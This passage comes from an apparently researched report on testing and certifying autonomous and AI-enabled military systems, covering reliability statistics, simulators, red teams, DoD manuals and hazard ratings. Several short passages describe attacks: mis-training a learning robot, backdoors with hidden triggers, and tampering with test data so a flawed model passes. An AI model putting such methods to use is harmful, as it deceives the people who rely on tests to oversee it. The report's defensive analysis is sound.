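The last assumption is doubtful when a decision has no single right answer. Independence is also hard to achieve. If the truck makes all 299 runs on one range in the same dry week, it passes the same landmarks in the same weather each time, so the runs provide much less evidence than 299 independent runs would.

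Adding a second program as a check may help less than buyers expect. Engineers from the chip maker NVIDIA told the National Academies committee that several neural networks can fail together from a single cause, and that no known technique can analyse these shared failures. If two networks each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same obstacle only one time in a million. But if both learned from pictures that never showed an obstacle in fog, both may fail in fog, and the rate at which they miss the same obstacle could be close to one in 1,000.

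An enemy breaks the second assumption on purpose. Suppose the truck always fails under one combination of conditions that normally occurs on one mission in 1,000. A random set of 299 runs has only about a 26% chance of including it. The truck could be 99.9% reliable in ordinary use, but an enemy who discovered the combination could try to create it on every mission. The average would then be of little use to the crew waiting for ammunition. More random runs would estimate the average more precisely, but testers would also have to search for the weakness as an enemy would.

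### Why a driving test is enough for a soldier

It may seem unfair to require a machine to complete 2,995 faultless journeys when armies do not require this of a new driver. The Defense Science Board noted in 2016 that people are learning systems that others already trust, and suggested that research on qualifying machines could start with how people qualify for a job.

In *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy*, Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2019) explain why this comparison has limits. They work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that serves the defence department. An 18-year-old has had years of practice in all kinds of places and has a general method of walking, so others can be confident that he or she can walk on sand, snow and asphalt. Nobody can assume that a machine has a general method, so its makers need evidence.

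A driving examiner who watches a candidate for 40 minutes relies on this background knowledge about people, so the examiner does not have to check whether the candidate will still recognise a pedestrian carrying a ladder. The Board's suggestion could work for a machine if engineers had good evidence of how well the machine's skills carry over to new conditions, but a short practical exam would not provide that evidence.

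### What an update does to old evidence

Test results apply to the version that the testers ran. If engineers change the truck's software after 299 successful runs, those runs show how the old version behaved. They may still be relevant, but somebody has to justify using them for the new version.

The Board's 2016 study concluded that testers could never exhaustively test software that learns and adapts in use. Such software may find better answers with experience, so a changed answer could be an improvement or a fault. The study recommended routine evaluation throughout the software's life. It also said operators should stop expecting weapons that "just work" out of the box, since they would have to spend time shaping this software. It called for a new approach to testing because the department's strict division between developmental and operational tests conflicted with the best known ways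 of managing such software.

The study also warned that an adversary could "mis-train" a learning system by presenting it with misleading situations. If a patrol robot learns from experience which vehicles are harmless, for example, an enemy could drive harmless trucks past it for weeks before sending one with a bomb. The robot could become dangerous in this way even if it had properly passed its tests.

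The National Academies pointed out in 2023 that most current AI models do not learn by themselves in the field. Engineers train and test them before deploying them. Most also give the same output for exactly the same input, and their results vary mainly because sensors, weather and other conditions vary. The study's summary is less clear on this, since it lists continuous learning that "continually changes fielded AI systems" among the main differences from older equipment. The chapter's more careful account is also more useful to testers, because if a model stays fixed until its engineers retrain it, they can test a specific version and know when to test again.

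Retraining may still be frequent. The National Academies considered it certain that deployed models would meet conditions missing from their training data, so engineers would need to keep collecting data and retraining. After each change, they must do regression testing to check that the new version can still do what the old one did. Running a full set of 2,995 tests after every monthly update would mean 35,940 runs a year.

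The National Academies agreed with the operational test office that critical systems, especially those that can lead to lethal force, need a new operational test before the forces field any "substantive" update. They called this a "mini-OT" and said it could be run in a simulation with realistic conditions. They expected that the amount of testing would depend on the size of the change and that later updates would usually need less.

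This is a practical compromise, but the size of a change can be a poor guide to its effects. When engineers change one line of ordinary software, they can often trace which functions use it. But retraining a neural network can alter many of its internal values at once, and the same study warned that a model's performance "could change significantly with every update". A team that adds pictures of one new vehicle may consider the change small, retest only that vehicle, and miss that the model has become worse at recognising another. The study left testers, developers and users to work out together which updates are substantive.

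The Air Force was not ready to do this work in 2023. The units that would receive the models had neither the capacity nor the trained staff to monitor, retrain or recertify them. The study also found no clear line between the developmental and operational testing of AI. Testers did not always know which requirements to test against, particularly once a model was part of a larger system. *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (Blatt, 2023), which announced the study, lists testing among the areas that needed immediate and sustained investment.

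In Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, one developer cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours by running models against data that their makers had not seen. But such tests measured only the accuracy of the model by itself, and could not show whether a drone crew would make better decisions with it.

An attacker who tampers with a model's training can plant a "backdoor", which makes the model misbehave when a particular trigger appears, such as an unusual mark on a vehicle. The National Academies warned that even the best current tests may not detect a backdoor before the trigger appears. Defences against other kinds of attack targeted known methods and did not work against new ones. They also often made the model less accurate.

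### Why test ranges destroy vehicles that improvise

Open-air tests are more dangerous than desk tests because the machine could leave the test area and hurt someone. The Defense Science Board reported in 2012 that test ranges managed this risk by planning a path for each uncrewed vehicle and confining it to an area based on that path. If the vehicle left the path, staff often aborted the test, and in many cases a termination system damaged or destroyed the vehicle.

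A rule that test ranges destroy any vehicle that leaves its planned course is reasonable for a missile, since a missile that turns off course has probably failed. But a drone that leaves its course to avoid a storm may be doing what it was designed to do, and the range might destroy it before the testers can learn from its behaviour. The rule can also distort the results. Runs in which the drone makes its own choices are more likely to end early, so the completed runs will make it look more predictable than it is.

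Ranges have a more flexible method, risk-based safety, in which staff estimate how likely a vehicle is to harm the public, range workers or valuable property, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The method had worked mostly for long-range missiles, whose movements and failures engineers understand well. For autonomous systems, the task force found that nobody could model the behaviour accurately enough. Testers need to watch a system move freely to build a good model, but they can't let it do so until they have one.

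A test range can avoid this circular problem by treating everywhere the vehicle could reach as dangerous and keeping people out. That is practical for a slow truck with little fuel, but hardly practical for an aircraft that can fly 1,000 kilometres.

In March 2025, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, called on the department to broaden its test safety policies for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It argued that losing a large uncrewed vehicle may be expensive but does not carry the same risk to life as losing a crewed one. This is a good reason to let testers risk more vehicles, but people on the ground are in as much danger from a falling drone as from a falling aeroplane of the same size and speed.

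### The Board's five research topics

The 2012 task force asked the department to review its research on test technology and to consider five topics:

- How to define test cases and expected results for systems that work in complex surroundings and do not always respond in the same way.
- How to measure trust that a system will interact with its human supervisor as intended.
- How to make the reasons for a system's decisions clearer to its users.
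- How to create realistic environments for operational tests and describe them accurately.
- How to use simulation to create useful test environments.

The department has since produced much guidance but has not clearly settled any of the five. In 2023 the National Academies found that the operational test office had not published formal department-wide guidance on AI. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), effective from 9 December that year, filled this gap with procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. For developmental testing, the department issued its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February and a separate guidebook for autonomous systems in September (Department of Defense, 2025). CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, explains in its slides that manuals set out what programmes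 must do and guidebooks show practitioners how to do it, and describes both as still evolving.

How to choose test cases and define expected results remains an open problem. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, an undated page from the office that wrote the guidebooks, says that methods and tools for assessing AI "are still emerging" and that many AI components have become difficult to test comprehensively. Zacharias (2021), then the operational test office's chief scientist, wrote in *Human-Autonomy Teaming* that current methods "don't deal well" with systems that change while people test them. He added that a monitor installed to keep a machine safe also needs testing.

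Research from outside the department does not always apply to defence programmes. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) found many new methods for testing AI inadequate for these programmes, because one organisation develops the system and a separate government organisation tests it. When a model fails, a company's own engineers can look through the training data, but government testers may have only the finished product.

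Work on trust has progressed further. In *T&E of Autonomous Systems*, Strausberger (2017) still had to ask what testers should measure, what would count as a pass and whether developmental testers, operational testers or trainers should do the job. He wanted testers to look for too much trust as well as too little. By September 2025 the developmental test office had a briefing on the subject from the research organisation MITRE. In that briefing, *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) recommended treating testing as a process that starts at the beginning of a system's life, not as a single event. But trustworthiness is a property of the machine, while the Board had asked about trust in how the machine would interact with its supervisor.

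Making an autonomous system's decisions clearer to users has probably become harder since 2012 as neural networks have spread. The National Academies still listed explainability among the main challenges in 2023, and the later guidance does not by itself show that the problem has been solved.

The department also needs better places to test. Zacharias listed shortages of testbeds, ranges and trained staff in 2021, and the safety rules that CNAS criticised in 2025 limit what testers can do on existing ranges. The Board and later reviewers put most of their hope in simulation because a computer can run thousands of cases without endangering anyone, but its results are only as reliable as its match with the real world.

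## Testing by simulation and throughout a system's life

In its 2016 study, the Defense Science Board proposed that the services test an autonomous system from its earliest design until its retirement, instead of only at the end of development. They would run most of the tests in simulation and use live trials to check the simulator. Over the next ten years, the defence department put much of this advice into manuals and guidebooks and, in September 2026, into an instruction on software.

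### One continuous cycle

The Defense Science Board kept the usual steps of a programme, from requirement and design through testing to training and use, but made them a cycle. Units experiment with an early version and work out how they would use it in war. That experience shapes the requirement, design, tests and training, and what crews learn in service shapes the next version.

Soldiers on exercise might find that an uncrewed ammunition truck stops whenever smoke drifts across the road. In a conventional programme, they might wait years for a fix in the next major upgrade. In the Board's cycle, engineers would add smoke to the simulator, change the software, test the new version on both the old cases and the smoky ones, and send it back to the unit for the next exercise.

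The Board wanted operators at all levels to use test methods during routine training. This would give testers far more hours of evidence than a test range can, but the evidence would be less reliable. A platoon with a delivery to make will not repeat a run at the same time of day to see whether low sun caused a fault, and its soldiers may learn to work around the fault without reporting it.

The Board also expected savings from modular software. If engineers can replace the route planner without touching anything else, they may not have to retest the whole truck. But that depends on how well they understand the links between modules. A new camera program might recognise obstacles more accurately but half a second later, so the truck would brake too late even though nobody had changed the braking software.

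### The Board's testing recommendations

Most military machines have a person watching who can correct their mistakes. An autonomous system may be out of contact for long periods, so it has to respond properly to whatever it meets without help. The Defense Science Board thought conventional tests could not check that. It proposed simulating thousands of cases and measuring how often the system met the required standard. Testers would then run extreme cases live to see whether the real system behaved like the simulated one.

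The Board recommended that the offices overseeing operational and developmental testing look for commercial practices to adopt or adapt for testing software that learns. It also recommended that they experiment with new methods for cases where the correct answer changes with context, experience and new data.

For autonomous systems in general, it wanted the department's testers to:

- make extensive use of live and simulated environments when deciding whether a system is ready to leave development;
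- set standards and guidelines for continuous verification and validation;
- start testing early and repeat it during development, operational testing and fielding;
- build up data for assessing autonomous functions, and add the results of live tests;
- include the conditions that an enemy would create, such as cyberattacks and jamming;
- plan to stay involved for the system's whole life, because it will change itself or people will change it.

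The under secretary in charge of buying was to require one consistent simulation strategy throughout a system's life. Programmes would use simulation to compare designs, predict performance and carry out tests, and later to support manufacturing, training, operations and maintenance. They would also use it to look for weaknesses from the requirements stage onwards. Buyers and trainers would coordinate the models they already had.

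The Defense Science Board suggested using supply-planning software to practise testing software that learns. Engineers would release the core functions first and let users try them while testing continued. Later releases might predict what a unit will need before it places an order. The test environment would simulate stocks, weather and people's mistakes, and would automatically track whether the plans were improving. If users found a release unacceptable, engineers would restore the previous one. This is a good safeguard for a supply plan, which someone can correct the next morning, but it does little good after a weapon has hit the wrong vehicle.

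Simulators can also help after a system enters service. In a DARPA robotics contest, when the radio link was too slow to show operators what the real robot was doing, they watched a simulated robot that predicted it. The Board pointed out that a robot could carry its own simulator and test each order before carrying it out, an idea related to run-time assurance. Some Aegis warships already had a second processor that let operators see the effect of a new function before it was added to the working combat system.

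All of this depends on how closely the simulator matches the real system. The Board wanted programmes to keep the two matched, and the government to have the full source of every model and all the data. In some programmes, engineers had built a model to help choose a design and then let it fall out of date, so it no longer matched the system. The Board offered little evidence for the approach. It reported that the approach had worked in commercial systems and cited Israel Aerospace Industries, which had run large numbers of digital experiments, but it gave no results. It also did not specify how accurate a simulator has to be.

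### Red teams at every stage

The Defense Science Board proposed that a red team, which plays the enemy, start by attacking a rough simulation. The team would try jamming, sending false sensor signals and intercepting messages, so that managers could drop a bad idea before spending much on it. It would attack again as the simulator became more detailed. Its members would have to know the mission well but think independently of the people running the programme. Because secrecy leaves qualified people scattered across many projects, the Board also proposed a network in which they could share methods, with help from the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command.

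Some weaknesses come from the requirement itself. If ammunition trucks must return to the depot whenever they lose their radio link, an enemy can send them all back by jamming it, even though the software is working as designed. The Board named return-to-base modes as an example of this problem. A red team can find this kind of weakness by reading the requirement, before anyone writes code.

Machine learning gives the red team more to attack. An enemy could tamper with a model's training, and could also alter the test data so that a poor model passes. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) includes altering test data in a list of attacks taken from a government classification.

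A red team's failure to find weaknesses does not prove that a system has none, and the Board accepted in 2016 that some would come to light only after deployment. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a roadmap from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) therefore suggest that testers estimate how quickly an enemy can find new ways to exploit the system and how quickly the American side can counter them. If the enemy finds a new exploit every two weeks and each takes six weeks to correct, about three will work at any given time, however well the system did in its original tests.

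### When the simulator is wrong about one condition

Testers who use a simulator to find a system's weak spots deliberately make the conditions harder, for example by steepening a slope until a truck slides. The number of failures in these runs is a poor measure of how the system performs on average, so testers need a separate set of random runs to estimate that.

Suppose the Army will accept an ammunition truck that fails on no more than 1% of its missions. The testers simulate 10,000 missions in the expected mix of conditions. Unknown to them, the simulator assumes that tyres grip wet clay as well as they grip wet gravel. The invented figures below show what the simulator predicts and what would really happen:

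| Condition | Share of missions | Failure rate in the simulator | Real failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 70% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Dust | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Wet clay | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All missions | 100% | 0.75% | 2.55% |

The simulator's overall rate is the average of the three rates, weighted by their shares of the missions:

(0.70 × 0.5%) + (0.20 × 1%) + (0.10 × 2%) = 0.75%

With 75 failures in 10,000 runs, the usual 95% margin of error is

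1.96 × √(0.0075 × 0.9925 / 10,000) = 0.0017, or 0.17 percentage points.

The testers would report a failure rate between 0.58% and 0.92%, and the truck would pass. In reality it would fail on 2.55% of missions, more than three times as often as predicted. Running a million simulated missions would shrink the margin of error to 0.017 points without correcting the estimate, so the testers would be more confident in a wrong answer.

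Now suppose they can do 30 live runs. If they divide the runs in proportion to the expected missions, only three will be on wet clay, and the chance of seeing a failure there is about 49%. But wet clay is already the worst of the three conditions in the simulator, so they could do 20 of the runs there. If the truck fails four times, the simulator's predicted failure rate of 2% is almost certainly too low, because at that rate four or more failures would happen in only about one in 1,700 sets of 20 runs.

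With four failures in 20 live runs, the 95% confidence interval for the truck's real failure rate on wet clay is about 6% to 44%. If the simulator's results for dry roads and dust are accurate, the truck's overall failure rate is between about 1.1% and 4.9%. Even the lower figure is above the Army's limit, so the 20 live runs reverse the conclusion drawn from 10,000 simulated runs.

The testers learn much less from the other ten live runs. Ten successes on dry or dusty roads would rule out only failure rates above about 26%, so the simulator could still be badly wrong there. Measurements are more informative than counts of passes and failures. If the simulator predicts that a loaded truck will stop in 12 metres on wet clay and the real one needs 19, an afternoon of braking tests could expose the mistake without a crash.

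A result of "99.25% successful, plus or minus 0.17 points" accounts only for random variation between simulated missions. The testers should also report how closely the simulator matched live measurements, in which conditions anyone had checked the match, and how much the result would change if the simulator were wrong in other conditions. The Army could then improve the truck or keep it off wet clay. Without missions on wet clay, the predicted failure rate is about 0.6%, but somebody, or the truck itself, has to recognise wet clay in time.

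### Machine-learned pilots in the X-62A

The best-known attempt to move machine-learned software from a simulator to a real aircraft is DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. In an August 2020 contest that led up to it, a program from Heron Systems won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot. The program had perfect information about its opponent's position, which no fighter pilot has. Its developers had trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score and adjusts itself to score better.

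The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that belongs to the Air Force's test pilot school in California. Machine-learned programs began flying it in December 2022. The programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, said early in 2023 that his team had met no major problems but had found some differences from the simulated results, as it expected. In April 2024 DARPA reported that the teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights up to September 2023.

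In September 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which they came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the software off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. DARPA did not announce who won. The tests mainly examined whether the software could fly safely and follow human pilots' rules for practice fights.

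This achievement is close to what the Board had in mind in 2016. Within a year, engineers simulated, flew, compared the results, changed the software and flew again. The safety pilots made that pace possible because they could prevent a mistake in the new code from causing a crash.

The flights are weak evidence of reliability. Twenty-one successes in a row would demonstrate only about 87% reliability at 95% confidence, even with unchanged software, and this software changed constantly. The dogfights were also practice fights at close range, in which nobody fired a missile or tried to deceive the software with false signals. DARPA published no detailed results, so outsiders cannot tell how far the aircraft's behaviour differed from the simulator's predictions, or therefore how much to trust the next simulation.

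### Later tests of uncrewed combat aircraft

An uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot, so its testers need other ways to limit the damage from a mistake. In July 2023 the Air Force Research Laboratory flew the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a jet-powered drone, for three hours under the control of machine-learned software. The laboratory said the software had first gone through millions of hours of simulation, flights in the crewed X-62A, and ground tests with the drone's own hardware. The X-62A flights let engineers find some faults while a pilot could still take over, but the two aircraft handle differently, so the software still had to be tested in flight on the drone itself.

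Two prototypes for the Air Force's planned fleet of uncrewed fighters flew for the first time in 2025, General Atomics' YFQ-42A in August and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. Anduril said its aircraft flew without a pilot steering it from the ground. First flights mainly show that an aircraft can take off, handle properly and land, so they reveal little about how it would behave in combat.

In a December 2025 test by Australia and Boeing, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. A crewed fighter supplied information about the target, and the crew of a command aircraft authorised the shot. The test showed that the aircraft could exchange data and carry out an attack together. A single planned shot at a target drone cannot show how often the system would succeed against an enemy trying to break the links between the aircraft.

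### Fielding a system one skill at a time

Some systems are too dangerous to test live and too complicated to simulate credibly. For these, Porter and colleagues propose copying the training of hospital doctors. A junior doctor learns many skills but at first performs only the safer ones, under supervision. The services would likewise field a system with only its least risky function active, while its riskier software ran in the background without acting and recorded what it would have done. As the recorded results improved, commanders would allow the system to do more and supervise it less.

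For example, the ammunition truck could start by following a lead vehicle with a driver. Its route planner would choose a route at each junction without controlling the truck, and testers would compare its choices with the driver's. This would yield thousands of decisions from real roads at little risk. The method is good at revealing strange decisions but much weaker at showing whether the machine could deal with their consequences. If the planner chose to turn into an orchard and the driver stayed on the road, testers would not learn what would have happened among the trees.

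The roadmap is meant to link broad advice, such as the Board's, to the test plans of individual programmes. It covers effectiveness, and the Institute left simulation and test efficiency for a planned second part. Many of its twelve recommendations concern access. Porter and colleagues want testers to have rights to a system's decision-making software and data, because contractors' claims of ownership had already turned several otherwise understandable systems into black boxes. They also want systems to record data about themselves, so that exercises and operations, as well as formal tests, produce evidence.

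With that access, testers could build and check a model of what drives a system's decisions. If they learned that the truck judges bridges by width alone, they could predict that it would cross any bridge that is wide enough, including a weak one they had never tested. Without such a model, they would know only how the truck handled the bridges they tried.

Other recommendations address problems that a test of one machine would miss. Porter and colleagues want regular exercises in which different autonomous systems and people interact. They also recommend measuring how well a system adapts to new tasks, because software tuned very closely to one job can be hard to change later.

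Testers also have to know which systems need such testing. The roadmap recounts that when the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked programmes whether they involved AI, none replied, although the centre itself had counted several hundred that did. Budgets or politics may have been among the reasons, but a programme that does not report its AI may never get the tests that AI requires.

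### Testing at three speeds

In 2024 the Defense Science Board returned to the subject . It concluded that tests tied to fixed stages of a purchase would fail for AI systems that keep changing. Its most useful addition was to match the tester's role to the speed of the updates:

| Example | Time available for an update | Tester's role |
|---|---|---|
| Software that recognises tanks and other major equipment | Long, because the equipment and sensors change slowly | In the loop: people check each new version |
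| Jammers against roadside bombs | Days or hours, because the enemy adapts quickly | On the loop: automated tests run, and people review the overall results |
| Electronic warfare against an enemy system that also adapts | Less than human reaction time | Out of the loop: the system adapts by itself within limits tested beforehand |

The Board thought today's methods were generally adequate for the slowest case. In the fastest, testers approve limits on the system's inputs and outputs. They can no longer approve the behaviour itself, because the system will develop some of it during the fight. The Board also wanted such systems to warn operators when their inputs are unlike anything in their training. Such warnings are sensible, but they are of little use when the system has to react faster than people can. The system would also need a safe action it can take by itself until an operator responds.

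The Defense Science Board wanted researchers to hand over their data, models and test results along with the technology before a programme begins, so that engineers don't have to repeat the work. It wanted the services to keep collecting data and users' comments from training and operations after operational testing. The Board also wanted operational tests to improve training. It quoted the test office's 2022 report, which found that soldiers using new Army command-post software had not received the training they needed to make full use of it.

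Threats can also change during development, so officials may write a requirement around one set of enemy weapons and test the finished system against another years later. The Board wanted each programme to have a team that keeps assessing the threat. It also wanted tests of whole missions involving several services' equipment, for example to check that one system can pass a target to another.

### The current manuals and guidebooks

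The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires testing to keep pace with changes to an AI model and to continue during operations. It also divides data into four sets. Developers use one to train the model and another to tune it, and they share a third with testers to evaluate the trained model. Testers keep an independent fourth set, which developers never see and which shares no examples with the others.

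Testers keep the independent set secret from developers, who might otherwise adjust the model until it did well on those examples and no others. The manual requires this set to include unfamiliar and misleading examples, and testers should make it larger over time. Keeping it secret becomes harder with use, because developers learn a little about its contents from each result that testers pass back.

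The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, which produced the winning program in 2020, or to generative AI, which includes large language models. The Department of Defense intends to extend the manual when methods for testing these kinds of AI mature. Directive 3000.09 still requires tests of weapons that use them, but testers have less guidance on how to conduct those tests.

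The department's two 2025 guidebooks cover developmental testing. Jordan and Sparrow (2025) introduced the first, on AI-enabled systems, in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*. The guidebook covers training data, artificial data, how much of a model's workings testers can see, and how AI affects the plan for using a system. Jordan and Sparrow were already inviting people to help with a second version.

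The second, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers machines that act physically in the world. It describes 13 difficulties and matches them to methods in a table. The methods include adversarial testing, tests after the forces have accepted a system, and trials on substitute vehicles. The guidebook also recommends combining live equipment, people in simulators and fully simulated forces in one test.

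One of its methods, automatic domain randomization, could have helped the testers of the ammunition truck. A computer varies the simulator's conditions over a wide range instead of using one best guess. If it had varied the tyres' grip from ice to dry tarmac, the simulated truck would have failed often on slippery ground, and the testers would have known to measure the grip of wet clay before trusting the simulator.

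The Department of Defense also acknowledges in the guidebook that autonomy moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. That is a fair description of systems that nobody is steering. But the guidebook does not cover organisational duties, so it does not establish who is responsible for a particular failure. It also excludes decision aids that do not act physically, such as a program that recommends targets to an officer.

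### The 2026 software instruction

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, brings the Board's continuous cycle into the rules for nearly all of the department's software. It requires the services to run automated "pipelines". When a programmer changes the code, a pipeline rebuilds the program, tests it, scans it for security faults and can deliver it to users. Under the instruction, teams test continuously rather than at "final gates".

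Operational testers must fit their evaluations into these pipelines. They must plan early, follow the software's development, and accept automated test results and data from systems in use if these are realistic enough. A single test can supply data to both developmental and operational testers, who evaluate it separately. This largely addresses the Board's 2016 complaint that the department divided the two kinds of testing too rigidly. For details of operational tests, the instruction refers to the Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024), a manual that replaced guidelines from 2010.

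The instruction encourages programmers to use AI but treats the code it produces as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to safety or security. Other AI-generated code must go through the same or similar reviews and security tests as code that people write, and teams must record which models they used. Developers remain accountable for the result. In *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, Harper (2026) took this to mean that staff could be "on the hook" if things go badly.

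Human review is a sensible requirement, but it will be hard to do well at the speed the Department of War wants. A programmer approving thousands of lines of usually correct code is in much the same position as a crew watching a usually correct missile system. The department also requires review of AI-written tests, but does not require the tests and the code to come from different models. If one model writes both and gets a requirement wrong, the faulty code may pass every time.

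The instruction exempts most research and prototype software until it becomes part of a purchase or enters operational use. Developers could therefore change an experimental program for a test aircraft quickly under looser rules, but they would need to produce the missing evidence before a military service adopted it.

The instruction requires automated evidence to have "sufficient operational fidelity" but sets no threshold, and the operational test office has had fewer people to judge it since the cuts of 2025. A pipeline could run the ammunition truck through 10,000 simulated missions every night and pass it every time, even if every run used the wrong figure for wet clay. The Department of War has assigned the under secretary for research and engineering to establish methods for validating models against operational data. Until programmes use such methods, more frequent testing will catch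 new software faults sooner without revealing existing faults in the simulator.

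## Certifying that a system is safe enough to field

Suppose an uncrewed ammunition truck completes 299 random test runs without a failure. The testers can claim with 95% confidence that it is at least 99% reliable, but they can't tell from the result whether one failure in 100 runs is acceptable. That rate may be acceptable on an empty desert track, but it almost certainly isn't on a road past a school. In certification, a named official makes that decision and accepts a stated risk for a stated use.

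An official's acceptance of a hazard is valid only for a given configuration, operating limits and environment, according to slides on US policy from NDIA, a defence-industry association. If engineers retrain the truck's camera software, or a commander moves the truck from the desert to a town, someone may have to accept the same hazard again.

Porter and colleagues noted in 2020 that the Defense Science Board's reports and others like them had "only partially touched on" how the Defense Department would certify autonomous systems. The department relies mostly on general safety rules, which engineers developed for software that people write line by line.

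### Who certifies an American weapon

No single office certifies a weapon. An armed drone has to satisfy at least four sets of officials:

| Question | Who answers it | What they sign |
|---|---|---|
| Is the risk of an accident acceptable? | The programme manager for low and medium risks, the executive in charge of a group of programmes for serious risks, and the service's chief buyer for high risks | An acceptance of each remaining risk |
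| Is the aircraft fit to fly? | The service's airworthiness authority | A finding that the design meets agreed criteria, with a risk rating for any that it misses |
| Is the weapon safe to store, carry and fire? | Weapons-safety boards | Findings on the weapon's safety evidence |
| Is the weapon lawful? | Authorised military or civilian lawyers | A legal review |

*DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a Department of Defense instruction on engineering, sets out the division of accident risks. Officials must accept a known risk before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. A representative of the future users must also agree to any serious or high risk. The department's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014) provides for a joint review of weapons that two or more parts of the department will use. The senior approval that Directive 3000.09 requires for some autonomous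 weapons is a separate policy decision.

The people who accept accident risks also have to deliver the weapon. A programme manager answers for cost and schedule, so refusing to accept a medium risk creates a problem for the manager's own programme. The users' representative is a useful check because the users will be standing near the weapon. But nobody in this process represents civilians, who may be in more danger than the crew if a drone picks its own targets.

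The services have begun to adapt these procedures to AI. The Army must formally release equipment before soldiers receive it. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes how the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command was revising its risk assessment for AI-enabled software and working on how to collect and curate the supporting data.

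### How MIL-STD-882 rates a hazard

Officials use the common scale in MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), to decide who must sign off on a risk. The current edition includes a September 2023 amendment, which GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists as the latest.

DeLuca and Vega (2024) explained to an industry conference in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* that the amendment added civilian harm. The 2012 text covers mishaps, which it defines as unintentional events. The new definition of civilian harm covers casualties and damage that result from military operations, which on an ordinary reading includes harm from a strike that went as planned, so safety engineers now apparently have to consider some harm that is not accidental.

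Under the 2012 text, engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability. A hazard is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently disable someone, do irreversible and significant damage to the environment, or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. Marginal and negligible hazards cause lesser injuries and losses. One death is enough for the top category, so a drone that might kill one driver by mistake gets the same severity rating as one that might hit a crowded market.

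The two ratings together give the level of risk:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard that could kill someone is always rated at least medium risk unless the designers eliminate it. If they can show that the hazard is "improbable" rather than "remote", the programme manager can accept the risk instead of the programme executive officer. "Improbable" generally means less than one chance in a million. If that chance is counted per weapon release, demonstrating it at 95% confidence would take almost three million releases without a mistake, so for most weapons the rating depends on engineering judgment.

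The standard also ranks ways of reducing a risk. Designers should remove the hazard if they can, and otherwise change the design, add a safety device or add a warning, in that order of preference. Procedures and training come last. Programmes should avoid relying on them alone for a catastrophic or critical hazard, though much of what the Army did about the Patriot after 2003 was training.

### Classifying a drone's weapon release

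Software needs a different method because nobody can look up how often a new program fails. According to slides from NDIA, analysts typically assume the software will fail, giving it a probability of 1 in a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that together would cause an accident. Suppose a drone's operator would fail to catch one wrong target in 50. The tree would then show a 1-in-50 chance of a mistaken release if the operator must approve each release, and a probability of 1 if not. Those figures wouldn't help anyone choose between two programs, since even a very good program gets a 1.

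The standard instead combines severity with how much control the software has over the hazard. In category 1, the software acts and nothing can detect a mistake and intervene safely. In category 2, an independent safeguard or a person has time to intervene. In category 3, the software gives a command but a "control entity" must complete it, and each hazardous condition has redundant, independent safeguards. Category 4 software only informs decisions, and category 5 software has no effect on safety.

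Consider an armed drone whose software identifies truck-mounted radars and releases a small bomb on them. If it mistakes a civilian truck for a radar, someone could die, so the severity is catastrophic whether or not an operator approves the release. The standard's table then gives each version a software criticality index, in which 1 is the most demanding:

| How the drone releases the bomb | Control category | Index | Required work |
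|---|---|---|---|
| The operator must approve, and has independent safeguards and a second source of information | 3 | 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, and in-depth safety testing |
| The drone releases by itself, but the operator has time to stop it | 2 | 1 | The same, plus analysis of the code |
| The drone releases by itself and nobody can stop it | 1 | 1 | The same, plus analysis of the code |

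Removing the operator's approval adds only code analysis to the work required. The work does not increase further when the operator can no longer stop the drone, because the index is already at its most demanding value.

The version that requires an operator's approval may not belong in category 3 either. If the operator sees only the drone's own picture, labelled "radar", the approval adds no second source of information. The crew that shot down the Tornado also lacked one. A careful safety engineer would probably put such a drone in category 2, where it would need the same analysis as a drone that fires by itself. The standard also does not define "control entity", so a programme might argue that a second computer qualifies.

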